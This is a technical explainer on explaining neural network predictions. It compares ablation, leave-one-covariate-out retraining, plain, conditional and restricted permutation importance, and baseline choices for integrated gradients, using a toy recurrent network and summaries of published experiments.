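Either x_1 or x_3 alone is enough to produce the output, so neither is necessary. Shapley values average an entry's effect over every order in which the entries could be added. In A, whichever of x_1 and x_3 is added first gets the full credit of 1, so each averages 0.5. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) treats Shapley values as a form of ablation that tests a much broader set of groups of entries.

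The ablation score of one part of an input can be a biased estimate of its Shapley value even when that part is statistically independent of the rest. With a fixed baseline of zeros, x_1 has an ablation score of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5 for any data, because the difference comes from how the network combines the entries. Sarpong and Commey describe ablating one part as an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value when the part is independent of the rest of the input, but this condition is not sufficient if they mean statistical independence.

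Ancona and colleagues looked for this problem in trained networks. They drew 100 random groups of entries of each size from an input, removed each group and compared the change in output with the sum of the group's single-entry scores. In all their experiments, which included an LSTM that classified film reviews, the correlation between these two values fell as the groups grew. Single-entry ablation identified the few most important inputs well but predicted the effect of removing many inputs together less well.

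### Too many groups to test

Testing every group would reveal all the redundancies, but the number of groups grows too fast. An input with n entries has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 groups of any size:

| Entries | Pairs | Groups of any size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (toy network) | 3 | 7 |
| 9 (hospital record) | 36 | 511 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 10³⁰ |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |

At 1,000 forward passes per second, testing the pairs in the last row would take about 14 hours for a single example.

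The usual solution is to test only meaningful groups, such as features, time steps or windows. A sequence of 100 steps has 5,050 windows of consecutive steps, which is few enough to test. But short windows miss redundant entries that are far apart. In sequence A, no window of two steps contains both x_1 and x_3, so every such window scores 0. The window of three steps scores 1, but x_2 gets the same score even though it contributes nothing.

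Li and colleagues instead searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the rating a network predicted from a hotel review. The reviews averaged 120 words, which allows more than 10³⁶ sets, too many to test one by one. So they trained a second network to select which words to erase, while the network under study stayed fixed. If the rating changed, the second network received a reward of 1 divided by the number of erased words, with an adjustment that favoured erasing or keeping neighbouring words together. The resulting set changes the rating but is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

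### Removing a feature and retraining

One can also remove a feature before training. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced this method as leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, where "covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature. It trains one model on all the features and another on the same data without feature j, then compares their errors on a new example:

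Δ_j = |y − F_(−j)(x_(−j))| − |y − F(x)|

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines a feature's LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) score as the average change in loss when the model is retrained without that feature. Scoring 100 features requires training 101 networks, one with all the features and one without each of them. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks can differ slightly even if they learn from the same data, and a small LOCO score may be noise.

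LOCO can give an input a score of 0 even when ablation shows that the network uses it. Suppose a second network computes min(1, x_1) and ignores the other entries. Like the toy network, it gets both sequences right. Setting x_1 to zero lowers its output for A from 1 to 0 and raises the average squared error over the two sequences from 0 to 0.5. But a network trained without x_1 could also make no errors by using x_3, which is 1 in A and 0 in B, in which case the LOCO score of x_1 would be 0.

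Li and colleagues used ablation to study networks that classify words by properties such as part of speech. The networks were not recurrent and took each word as a vector of 50 numbers. With GloVe, a common set of word vectors, the researchers found that the 31st number dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, the 26th number became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, the networks performed as well as before. Both numbers were correlated with how common a word is, and the other 48 evidently carried enough information to replace them.

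LOCO therefore measures whether the remaining features can replace the lost information. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes this as a feature's usefulness for training a given type of model. LOCO would suit a hospital that is deciding whether to stop paying for a sensor, but not an auditor who needs to know whether the network now in use relies on patients' postcodes. That network could rely heavily on postcodes even if their LOCO score were zero, because a network retrained without them might perform equally well using income.

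Retraining does not solve the problem of redundancy either. In the toy dataset, a network trained without x_1 can use x_3, and one trained without x_3 can use x_1, so both inputs have LOCO scores of 0. A network trained without either has only x_2, which is 0 in both sequences, so its best output is 0.5 each time, with an average squared error of 0.25. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) criticises LOCO for missing the value of such groups of interchangeable inputs. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) points out that the definition extends easily to leaving out several features at once, but every group then needs its own trained model.

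### The effect of one intervention

Ablation compares the outputs for two actual inputs, so it can detect effects that a gradient score misses. For example, ablation gives x_3 a score of 1 in the sequence (0, 0, 2), where a gradient score misses its effect.

Writing ablation in terms of slopes makes it easier to compare with integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues show that with a zero baseline, an entry's ablation score equals its value multiplied by the output's average slope as that entry alone rises from zero. For x_1 in sequence A, the path runs from (0, 0, 1) to (4, 0, 1). Because x_3 is already present, h_3 starts at 1 and the output stays at its cap, so the average slope and the score are both 0. Integrated gradients give x_1 a score of 0.5 because their path raises all the entries together from zero.

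An ablation score is exact for the replacement the user made, but it may not hold for any other. If F = x·(2 − x) and x is 2, replacing x with 0 leaves the output at 0, so x scores 0. Replacing x with 1 raises the output to 1, so x scores −1. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) notes that neural networks in general are nonlinear, so the result of changing one set of inputs in one way does not generalise to other changes.

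Ablation also changes only the patient's record, not the patient. If the last temperature reading scores 0.3, the network's estimate of the risk would be 0.3 lower with a neutral reading in its place. Bringing down the fever would not necessarily reduce the patient's actual risk by 0.3. Treatment could also change the heart rate and oxygen saturation, and the network may have learned to use fever as a sign of an infection that would still be there.

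## How permutation importance is calculated, and what correlated inputs do to it

Ablation replaces an input with a value the user picks, whereas permutation importance takes its replacements from other examples in the dataset. Shuffling heart rate across hospital records, for example, leaves each record with its own temperature and oxygen readings but another patient's heart rates. Every value in the shuffled data is real, but some of the combinations may be impossible, and most objections to the method are based on this problem.

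The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the score in 2001 for random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the importance of feature j as

VI_j = Σ_i [L(y_i, F(x_i^(π,j))) − L(y_i, F(x_i))]

Here L is the loss, y_i is the target of example i, and x_i^(π,j) is example i with its value of feature j replaced by the one the shuffle π assigns. Dividing by the number of examples gives the rise in average loss. Breiman trained each tree on a random sample of the data, scored it on the examples outside that sample, and averaged the results over the trees, as Zhu and Apley describe in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025).

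Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any trained model by shuffling the inputs of the model as a whole. Their score, model reliance, is the expected loss when the feature's value comes from a different, independently drawn example, divided by the ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. The ratio can fall below 1 if, for instance, the model's prediction rises with a feature that actually lowers the target. Fisher and colleagues also allow the score to be the difference between the two losses. The difference is necessary for the toy network because its ordinary loss is zero.

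### The algorithm

1. Choose a dataset and a loss, and calculate the network's average loss.
2. Shuffle one feature's values between the examples, leaving the other features and the targets in place.
3. Run the network on the shuffled data and calculate the average loss again.
4. Subtract the original loss from the new one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles and average the results.
6. Restore the feature's values and move on to the next feature.

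With 1,000 examples, 100 features and ten shuffles of each, this takes 1,001,000 forward passes. It requires no gradients and no retraining.

On average, a random shuffle leaves one example with its own value. This shrinks the expected score by a factor of (n − 1)/n, which matters only in small datasets. Fisher and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every example the feature's value from every other example in turn. That also removes the randomness of the shuffle, but it takes n(n − 1) passes per feature, or about four million for 2,000 examples. Their faster version splits the dataset in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves, which takes only n passes.

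### Error bars and the choice of data

Scores vary because the shuffle is random and because the dataset is only a sample. Repeating the shuffle reduces only the first kind of variation. For example, shuffling data from the same 100 patients a thousand times cannot show how the score would change with 100 different patients.

Estimating that uncertainty requires measuring how much the rise in loss varies between examples. In *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) average each test example's rise over many shuffles, then average over the examples. They divide the result by its estimated standard deviation and convert it to a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high if the feature were irrelevant. They use a modified shuffle because the ordinary one can give badly wrong p-values when features are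 correlated.

Permutation importance shows what the network used to fit its examples if it is calculated on training data, and what helps the network predict new examples if it is calculated on held-out data. If a network has memorised its training patients by their record numbers, shuffling those numbers will raise its training loss sharply. Shuffling them should leave the loss on new patients about the same, because the numbers never helped there.

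Breiman's method for random forests used held-out examples. For other models, Hooker and Mentch accept either training or held-out data, and they used training data in their own experiments. Fisher and colleagues prove that scores from training data can be accurate if the sample is large enough and the class of possible models is limited enough. This offers little reassurance for a large neural network, which belongs to a very flexible class.

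### Swapping values in the toy dataset

With only two sequences, a shuffle either changes nothing or swaps values between A and B. In recurrent networks, users can shuffle whole series, windows or single steps. The swaps here are of single steps:

| Entries swapped | A becomes | Output (target 1) | B becomes | Output (target 0) | Mean squared loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
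| x_1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x_2 | 4, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x_3 | 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x_1 and x_3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping either x_1 or x_3 raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. The whole rise for x_1 comes from the sequence (4, 0, 0), which is not in the dataset. The network outputs 1 for it, which counts as an error because the rest of the sequence comes from B, whose target is 0. But the right output for (4, 0, 0) is unknown, and 1 would be correct if the true rule is that the target is 1 whenever x_1 is 4.

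Swapping x_1 and x_3 together avoids this problem. The swap turns A into B and B into A but leaves their targets in place, so the network receives only sequences from the dataset. It gets both wrong, and the score is 1.

x_2 scores 0 for a different reason. The network gives it twice the weight of x_1, but x_2 is 0 in both sequences, so swapping it changes nothing. Permutation importance can only detect reliance on features that vary in the dataset. In a medical example from Fisher and colleagues, every patient received a treatment, so scrambling the treatment column would not change the loss.

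### In a linear model, correlation does not change the score

Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares and scored on its training data, the expected value of VI_j over all shuffles is

2·β_j²·Σ_i (x_ij − x̄_j)²

where β_j is the model's coefficient for feature j, x_ij is the feature's value in example i and x̄_j is its average. The proof splits the rise in squared loss into two parts:

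(y − F')² − (y − F)² = (F − F')² + 2·(y − F)·(F − F')

F and F' are the predictions before and after the shuffle. Least squares makes the errors, y − F, uncorrelated with every feature, so the last term averages to zero. The remaining term is β_j² times the squared difference between the feature's old and new values. Shuffling pairs these values at random, so their squared difference averages twice the feature's variance.

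If a feature has the values 0 and 2 and a coefficient of 3, the formula gives 2·9·(1 + 1) = 36. Half of all shuffles change nothing, and the other half move each prediction by 6, which adds 6² + 6² = 72 to the loss. The average increase is therefore also 36.

The formula doesn't include correlations between features, so a feature with a given coefficient in a linear model gets the same score whether the other features are unrelated or nearly identical to it.

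### Ten features, two of them correlated

More flexible models do not behave this way. Hooker and Mentch generated data from a linear rule, so that they knew how important each feature was:

y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0·x_6 + 0.5·x_7 + 0.8·x_8 + 1.2·x_9 + 1.5·x_10 + noise

These are ten separate features, not time steps, and each was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. All the features were independent except x_1 and x_2, whose correlation parameter the researchers set to 0 or 0.9. They trained a random forest, a linear model and a non-recurrent neural network with 20 hidden units on 2,000 observations, then shuffled each feature and ranked the scores. They report average ranks over 50 simulations, although one figure caption gives 10.

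When all the features were independent, permutation importance gave the same order for all three models, with x_1 to x_5 tied, as they should be, because their coefficients are equal. At a correlation of 0.9, it ranked x_1 and x_2 above x_3, x_4 and x_5 for the random forests and neural networks, and often above x_9, which has a larger coefficient. For the linear models, the order stayed correct, as the theorem predicts.

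Hooker and Mentch then lowered the coefficients of x_1 and x_2 to 0.8, which should have ranked these two features below x_3, x_4 and x_5. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even modest correlations pushed the pair above the three more important features. Larger samples corrected the ranking when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, they brought the pair's average rank closer to the correct value but never all the way.

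Someone who used these scores to discard features could therefore keep two that largely duplicate each other and throw away a more useful one.

### Extrapolation as the cause

Hooker and Mentch blame extrapolation, or making predictions for inputs far from the training data. If two features rise and fall together, no training example pairs a high value of one with a low value of the other. Shuffling either feature creates many such pairs. In a dataset that records both sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling pregnancy produces records of pregnant men. The score then depends on predictions that the training data never constrained.

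A smaller experiment shows how this inflates a score. The target was x_1 plus noise. A second input, x_2, had a correlation of 0.9 with x_1 but no effect on the target. Near the training data, the random forests' predictions correctly depended only on x_1, but away from it they also changed with x_2. Each tree predicts an average of nearby training examples, and for an unusual pair of values the nearest examples may be similar in x_2 instead of x_1. The shuffled points filled the whole square of possible values, including the corners where this happens, so the irrelevant x_2 appeared important.

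Hooker and Mentch found a different problem with neural networks. They trained 100 of them on such data, and the predictions varied much more from network to network outside the training data than inside it. This variation makes the shuffled feature look more important.

A later experiment suggests that neural networks do not always have this problem. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature test with 2,000 observations and 50 replications. Only the random forest inflated the scores of x_1 and x_2. The neural network's scores stayed close to those for independent features. Its mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, equal to the variance of the noise, compared with 0.12 for the forest. The network had therefore learned the linear rule almost perfectly, and it apparently continued to follow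 that rule outside the data. Permuting correlated inputs makes a model extrapolate, but how much this distorts the scores depends on what the network learned.

Low loss on held-out data does not guarantee good predictions on shuffled data, because held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples and shuffled ones may not. The guarantees for permutation importance in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) formally require an extra assumption, that the shuffled inputs could also occur in the original data. For example, a shuffle that produces records of pregnant men violates this assumption.

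Whether extrapolation makes a score wrong also depends on what the user wants to know. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, an expanded version of a paper by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), treats the score as an estimate of a feature's importance in the true relationship between inputs and target, and contrasts this with a "model audit", which only summarises how a fixed model behaves. For an auditor, a network's response to a strange record is part of its behaviour, and it could matter if a faulty sensor produced such records. But the auditor still has no correct target for them, so the rise in loss is hard to interpret.

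### Shuffling only between similar examples

Conditional permutation avoids impossible combinations by shuffling a feature only between examples with the same values for the other features. Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests in 2008, and Fisher and colleagues define one for any model. In Fisher and colleagues' example, a model predicts promotion from age and wealth. Exchanging wealth only between people of the same age shows how much the model relies on information in wealth that age does not provide.

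In the toy dataset, the conditional scores of x_1 and x_3 are both 0. Values are swapped only between sequences that match on the other entries, so x_1 can't be swapped because A and B differ in x_3, and x_3 can't be swapped because they differ in x_1. These scores correctly measure unique information, since either entry alone identifies the sequence. Swapping x_1 and x_3 together still gives a score of 1, because A and B match on x_2, the only other entry.

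Few real examples match exactly on every other feature, so Fisher and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first gives each combination of values a weight that depends on how likely it is, so impossible combinations get a weight of zero. The second predicts the feature from the remaining features and shuffles only the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. For example, if a patient's heart rate is predicted from temperature and oxygen readings to be 100, and the shuffle gives that patient another patient's residual of 5, the new value is 105. This second method assumes that residuals have the same distribution for every kind of patient.

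A user can also match on only some of the other features. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a package for the statistical language R, calls this relative feature importance. It treats plain permutation, which matches on none of the other features, and conditional permutation, which matches on all of them, as the two extremes. In the toy dataset, x_1 scores 0.5 if the sequences must match only on x_2, and 0 if they must match on x_3.

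### False positives

Conditional permutation is clearly better for testing whether a feature carries any information of its own. Suppose x_1 and x_2 each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The target equals x_2, and x_1 has no effect on it. A slightly wrong model predicts 0.1·x_1 + 0.9·x_2. Its expected squared error is only 0.002, because x_1 is a good substitute for the missing tenth of x_2. Shuffling x_1 raises the error to 0.02, so x_1 scores 0.018. If the features were uncorrelated, the error would be 0.02 before and after the shuffle, and x_1 would score 0.

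The false score comes from the model's wrong coefficients, not from chance, so more test data will not remove it. Chamma and colleagues prove this for linear models. Shuffling only the residuals keeps the correlation of 0.9, so the error stays at 0.002 and the score is 0. The plain score is a false positive only if it is read as a claim about the target, because the model does use x_1.

Chamma and colleagues tested plain and conditional permutation with deep neural networks on 300 simulated examples with 100 features, only five of which affected the target. The features came in ten blocks, with correlations of 0 to 0.8 within each block. The researchers wanted no more than 5% of the irrelevant features to be judged important. Plain permutation exceeded this rate as the correlation rose, while conditional permutation did not. The two methods were almost equally good at ranking relevant features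 above irrelevant ones, so correlation mainly made plain permutation worse at determining which scores differed from zero.

In another comparison with 1,000 examples, leaving a feature out and retraining (LOCO) also controlled false positives, but it missed many relevant features. Conditional permutation found more of the relevant features when used with neural networks.

The researchers also predicted the ages of 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Plain permutation identified 66 brain measurements as important, and conditional permutation rejected 16 of them. This fits the theory, but nobody knows which of those measurements truly matter.

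Conditional permutation needs an extra model for each feature to predict it from the others, and its p-values are reliable only if those models are accurate. The proof that it controls false positives also assumes large samples and a network that converges on the best possible predictions.

### Retraining after the shuffle

Permute-and-relearn shuffles a feature and then trains a new model on the shuffled data, instead of running the original model on that data. The shuffled feature is noise, which the new model can learn to ignore. The difference between the two models' losses shows how much accuracy depends on having the feature available. LOCO measures nearly the same thing, but shuffling keeps the number of inputs the same, which makes the two models easier to compare statistically.

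Hooker and Mentch prove that for linear models, conditional permutation, LOCO and permute-and-relearn give approximately the same scores, up to a constant factor. All three scores depend on the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. In simulations with 200 observations, the three methods also ranked the features in the same order for random forests and neural networks, and none inflated the scores of the correlated pair.

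The choice of method can change conclusions on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked as important by Breiman's score but near the bottom by permute-and-relearn. The retrained forest probably replaced temperature with another feature in the dataset, how warm the air felt. The low score therefore does not mean the original forest ignored temperature.

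As with LOCO, the score no longer describes a single trained network, and every feature requires another round of training. Hooker and colleagues also warn that, with retraining, adding a shuffled feature can improve the predictions when the features carry little information about the target. Their preferred method, condition-and-relearn, requires modelling how the feature depends on the others, drawing replacement values from that model, and then training a new prediction model with those values.

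### Restricted permutations

Even shuffled residuals can produce impossible values. If a patient's predicted oxygen saturation is 98% and the shuffled residual is +4 percentage points, the new reading is 102%. Borgonovo and colleagues prevent this by using each value's rank to place it on a normal curve, so that a feature's median falls at zero and its lowest reading far below zero. They predict each converted feature from the others, shuffle the residuals, add them back to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale. The new readings always fall within the observed range.

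Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new examples have the same distribution as the originals if the converted features jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution. The ten-feature simulation meets this condition by design, but real data may not. A second version uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features that preserve their correlations with the other features.

In the ten-feature test, the correct conditional score for x_1 and x_2 is about 0.167 when they are independent and 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. Both restricted methods came close to 0.033 for the linear model and the neural network, but their results for the random forest varied more.

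The researchers then used data on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. A linear regression with interactions between pairs of features explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. Under plain permutation, its most important feature was the share of land zoned for large plots, with a score of about 220. The variance of the prices was only 84, so predictions made with this feature shuffled were much worse than guessing the average price for every area. The rank-based method reduced the score to 0.72, but the knockoff method reduced it only to 54. This gap shows how much a restricted score can depend on how the user generates the replacement values.

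In the neural network, the score for the "access to highways" feature was about four times as high under plain permutation as under restricted permutation, though the top features stayed the same. The random forest's scores changed little, but in the ten-feature test it was the only model that inflated the pair's scores. The type of model is therefore a poor guide to whether extrapolation will be a problem.

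Borgonovo and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to extrapolation, and a score of 220 is hard to explain otherwise. But restricting the shuffle also removes credit for information that a feature shares with others. In the ten-feature test, the linear model had almost no extrapolation error, yet its scores for x_1 and x_2 fell by about 80% under the restricted shuffle, so such a drop does not by itself prove that the plain score was wrong.

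### What should a duplicated feature score?

Suppose a network has learned the rule x_1 + x_2 + 0.5·x_3 exactly. All three features have a variance of 1, x_1 and x_2 have a correlation of 0.9, and x_3 is independent of both. With squared error as the loss, the expected scores are:

| Method | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain permutation | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

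Conditional permutation multiplies the scores of x_1 and x_2 by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which puts x_3 first even though its coefficient is half as large. As the correlation approaches 1, the scores of x_1 and x_2 approach 0. Zhu and Apley consider this fault as serious as extrapolation, because a user could conclude that neither feature influences the output. They also point out that a correlation in the training data may not hold later, for example if someone starts to control one of the features independently.

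*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) takes the opposite view. It treats plain permutation as flawed because a feature's score may not fall to 0 when another feature becomes a near copy of it. Each view suits a different purpose. A hospital deciding whether to buy a second thermometer wants the duplicate to score 0, but an engineer who needs to know what happens if one thermometer fails does not.

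Zhu and Apley propose a score that avoids extrapolation and doesn't shrink when inputs are correlated. They change a feature in small steps, each time using only examples whose actual value is close by, and add up the resulting changes in output along paths through the data. The score is the variance of these sums. In the example, the scores are 1, 1 and 0.25, the squares of the coefficients. Because the score measures changes in the output and not in the loss, it can be high for a feature that makes the predictions worse.

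Borgonovo and colleagues built two scores from similar small changes. One was far from their correct values. In the ten-feature test, the other scored the first five features equally, even though x_1 and x_2 are correlated. Equal scores are correct by Zhu and Apley's standard, because all five features have the same coefficient, but Borgonovo and colleagues describe this result as treating the features as if they were uncorrelated.

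A user can avoid the dispute by shuffling correlated features as a group, so that each example receives both values from the same example. In the example above, x_1 and x_2 together score 7.6. Their separate scores add up to 4 under plain permutation and 0.76 under conditional permutation, and Hooker and Mentch note that no combination of single-feature scores can recover the joint score. Shuffling the group keeps the correlation between its members, but it can still create impossible combinations with features outside the group. The group's single score also doesn't show how much the network relies on each member.

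## Choosing the baseline that stands for an absent input

Integrated gradients (IG) and ablation need a baseline because a trained network requires a number for every entry. Ancona and colleagues point out that the baseline value could also be a genuine reading, so the network processes a 0 that means "missing" the same way as a measured 0.

Researchers disagree about what makes a good baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues want one for which the network's prediction is neutral. Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, add that the output at the baseline should be the same for every example, since otherwise scores from different examples have different starting points. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, want replacement values that remove information without making the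 input unlike the training data. They tried many kinds of noise, constants and local averages on image networks, and none managed this. The more information a replacement removed, the less the image resembled the training data. With most replacements, the network still confidently predicted a class when the replacement filled the whole image, so those baselines weren't neutral either.

### Zeros

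Zero is the typical baseline for time series, according to *TIMING* (2025). Ancona and colleagues give a reason for choosing it. If a network has no constant terms and all its activation functions pass through the origin, an input of zeros produces an output of zero.

An LSTM without constant terms also outputs zero when its inputs are all zero, even though its gates are at 0.5. The new content is tanh(0) = 0, so the cell state is 0.5·0 + 0.5·0 = 0 at every step, and the hidden state is therefore 0. Trained networks do have constant terms, but Ancona and colleagues report that the output for zeros is often still close to zero.

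Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend zeros for images, arguing that people and networks read pixel values upwards from zero. They concede that an object detector still outputs boxes and class probabilities for a black image, and propose using those outputs as the reference. IG already uses the model's output at the baseline as its reference, but the user has to know what that output is.

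A raw zero can also be an extreme value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a network that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A zero baseline then compares every patient with one whose blood sugar is fatally low.

### Averages and the blind spot

Researchers often standardise a feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which turns the mean into zero. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) uses a zero baseline for weather forecasts because zeros then describe a neutral atmosphere, so an absent input is treated as having its average value.

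IG multiplies each average slope by x_i − x'_i, so an entry equal to its baseline always scores zero. Ablation with a fixed baseline also gives such an entry zero, since replacing a value with itself changes nothing. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a patient whose blood sugar really was zero, which would score zero under a zero baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose black pixels score zero if the baseline is a black image.

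When a series is standardised, a baseline of zero is its average, so IG gives no credit to an input with an average value, even if that value is informative. Suppose a network has learned that a normal heart rate during a high fever is a warning sign, and computes F = x_2·(1 − x_1), where x_1 is the standardised heart rate and x_2 the standardised temperature. For a patient with x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 2, the output is 2. IG gives all the credit to temperature and none to heart rate, although x_1 = 1 would have reduced the output to 0.

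Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any input that equals its baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues note that this follows from the definition of a baseline, because a method should not assign importance to an absent input. When the baseline is the average reading, the zero score is a mistake only if an average reading carries information that a missing one would not.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used the mean state as the baseline for Lorenz-63, a three-variable model of convection whose state loops around two lobes. All three variables had little importance near the centre. The formula tends to produce small scores wherever the state is close to its mean, so little can be learned about the network from this pattern. The paper also warns that a mean state may never occur in the data.

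A baseline can also cause problems if the output is already at its cap there. In the toy network, the mean of sequences A and B is (2, 0, 0.5), which gives h_3 = 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 and an output of 1, the cap. Between this baseline and A, h_3 rises from 1 to 2 but the output stays at 1. Every slope along the path is therefore zero, and so is every IG score. These scores satisfy completeness, because 1 − 1 = 0, but they attribute none of A's high output to its inputs. From the same baseline, B's scores are −0.5, 0 and −0.5.

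This happens because the average input does not produce the average output of 0.5. The network gives the mean sequence the same output as A. Running the baseline through the network before using it would reveal this.

Some researchers look for a neutral baseline directly. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes the baseline as an input on the decision boundary, where a classifier is undecided. But many inputs lie on that boundary. If the toy network's cut-off is an output of 0.5, (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5) are equally neutral. The IG scores of A are 0.17, 0 and 0.33 from (2, 0, 0), and 0.33, 0 and 0.17 from (0, 0, 0.5). The choice between these two baselines therefore determines whether x_1 or x_3 scores twice as high as the other.

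### Noise and smoothing

A noise baseline represents an absent input as random readings of the usual size with no pattern over time. This avoids always giving low scores to values near one fixed baseline, but a random value may fall close to the actual one, and that entry then gets a low score by accident. Averaging over many draws reduces this problem. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) objects that uniform noise is an outlier the network has never seen, so it is no more meaningful than a zero baseline.

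A baseline made by blurring an image or smoothing a series represents absence as a loss of detail. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this favours rapid changes, since a value similar to its neighbours barely changes when blurred. If a patient's heart rate stays at 118 for the whole record, smoothing leaves it at 118, so IG scores every heart-rate entry zero, even if the sustained high rate is why the network predicted danger.

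Sturmfels and colleagues also consider a baseline in which every pixel is as far as possible from its actual value. This avoids the blind spot, but the baseline then contains a lot of information about the original image, so it can hardly represent an absent input.

### Training examples as baselines

Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed, uses real examples as baselines and averages the scores:

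EG_i = E[(x_i − x'_i) · ∂F/∂x_i(x' + α·(x − x'))]

Here E is the average over baselines x' drawn from the training data and over values of α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. An absent input is treated as unknown, so it could have any value that occurs in the data. The scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over the data.

For sequence A, half of the draws use A itself as the baseline and give zeros. The other half use B and give 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The expected gradients are therefore 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which add up to 1 − 0.5. Averaging the scores gives a sensible answer here, while using the mean of the examples as a single baseline gives only zeros.

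*GANMEX* (2020) argues that averaging over the training set does not help, because objects appear in different places and the average image looks nearly uniform. This objection does not apply to expected gradients, which averages the scores computed with individual training images as baselines, not the images themselves. In a linear network, however, both methods give the same scores, so an input value equal to its training-set average still scores zero.

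The choice of replacement changes both IG and ablation in the toy network. In this table, smoothing averages each entry with its immediate neighbours, and ablation of a pair takes both replacement values from the same sequence:

| Replacement for A's entries | IG scores of x_1, x_2, x_3 | Ablation of x_1 or x_3 alone | Ablation of x_1 and x_3 together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
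| Means (2, 0, 0.5) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed A (2, 1.67, 0.5) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples from the data | 0.25, 0, 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

*FRInGe* (2026) says expected gradients makes scores more stable in practice, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) finds that the method often overrates irrelevant background. Expected gradients also needs more samples than IG because it averages over baselines as well as points on the path. Although both ends of each path are real examples, the points between them may not be. The point halfway between A and B, (2, 0, 0.5), is not in the toy dataset, and perhaps not in any realistic one.

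### Samples that fit the remaining inputs

A user can instead draw replacements that are plausible given the rest of the input, as conditional permutation does. "Absent" then means that the reading is unknown, though one can still partly infer it from the rest of the record. FIT, a time-series method covered below, draws its replacements from a learned model.

These replacements look realistic, but they may restore the information that ablation is meant to remove. If a patient's oxygen saturation is 98% at steps 1 and 3, a good model of the data will put about 98% at step 2 as well, and that entry's score will be close to zero even if the network relies on it heavily. In the toy dataset, x_1 and x_3 each score zero in A, as they did under conditional permutation. A poor model of the data may produce unrealistic replacements.

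### How much the baseline matters for signals

A recent comparison on brain recordings found little difference between baselines. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a convolutional network to detect depression from electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of 140 people, half of whom had the diagnosis. They calculated IG scores for the 19 EEG channels and describe testing a zero baseline against Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The channel rankings agreed closely across all five splits of the data.

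This result doesn't show that the choice is harmless. The researchers had standardised the recordings, so both baselines were centred on the same value. They also averaged absolute scores over time and people, which could hide large differences at individual moments. Scores for short periods were unstable and showed no consistent pattern. The results section instead describes the comparison as one between person-specific baselines and a zero baseline, so it is unclear which pair agreed.

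In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) use the resting electrocardiogram (ECG) as the baseline because cardiologists compare an ECG with one recorded at rest. They reject a baseline of zeros because no condition of the heart produces an ECG that is zero throughout.

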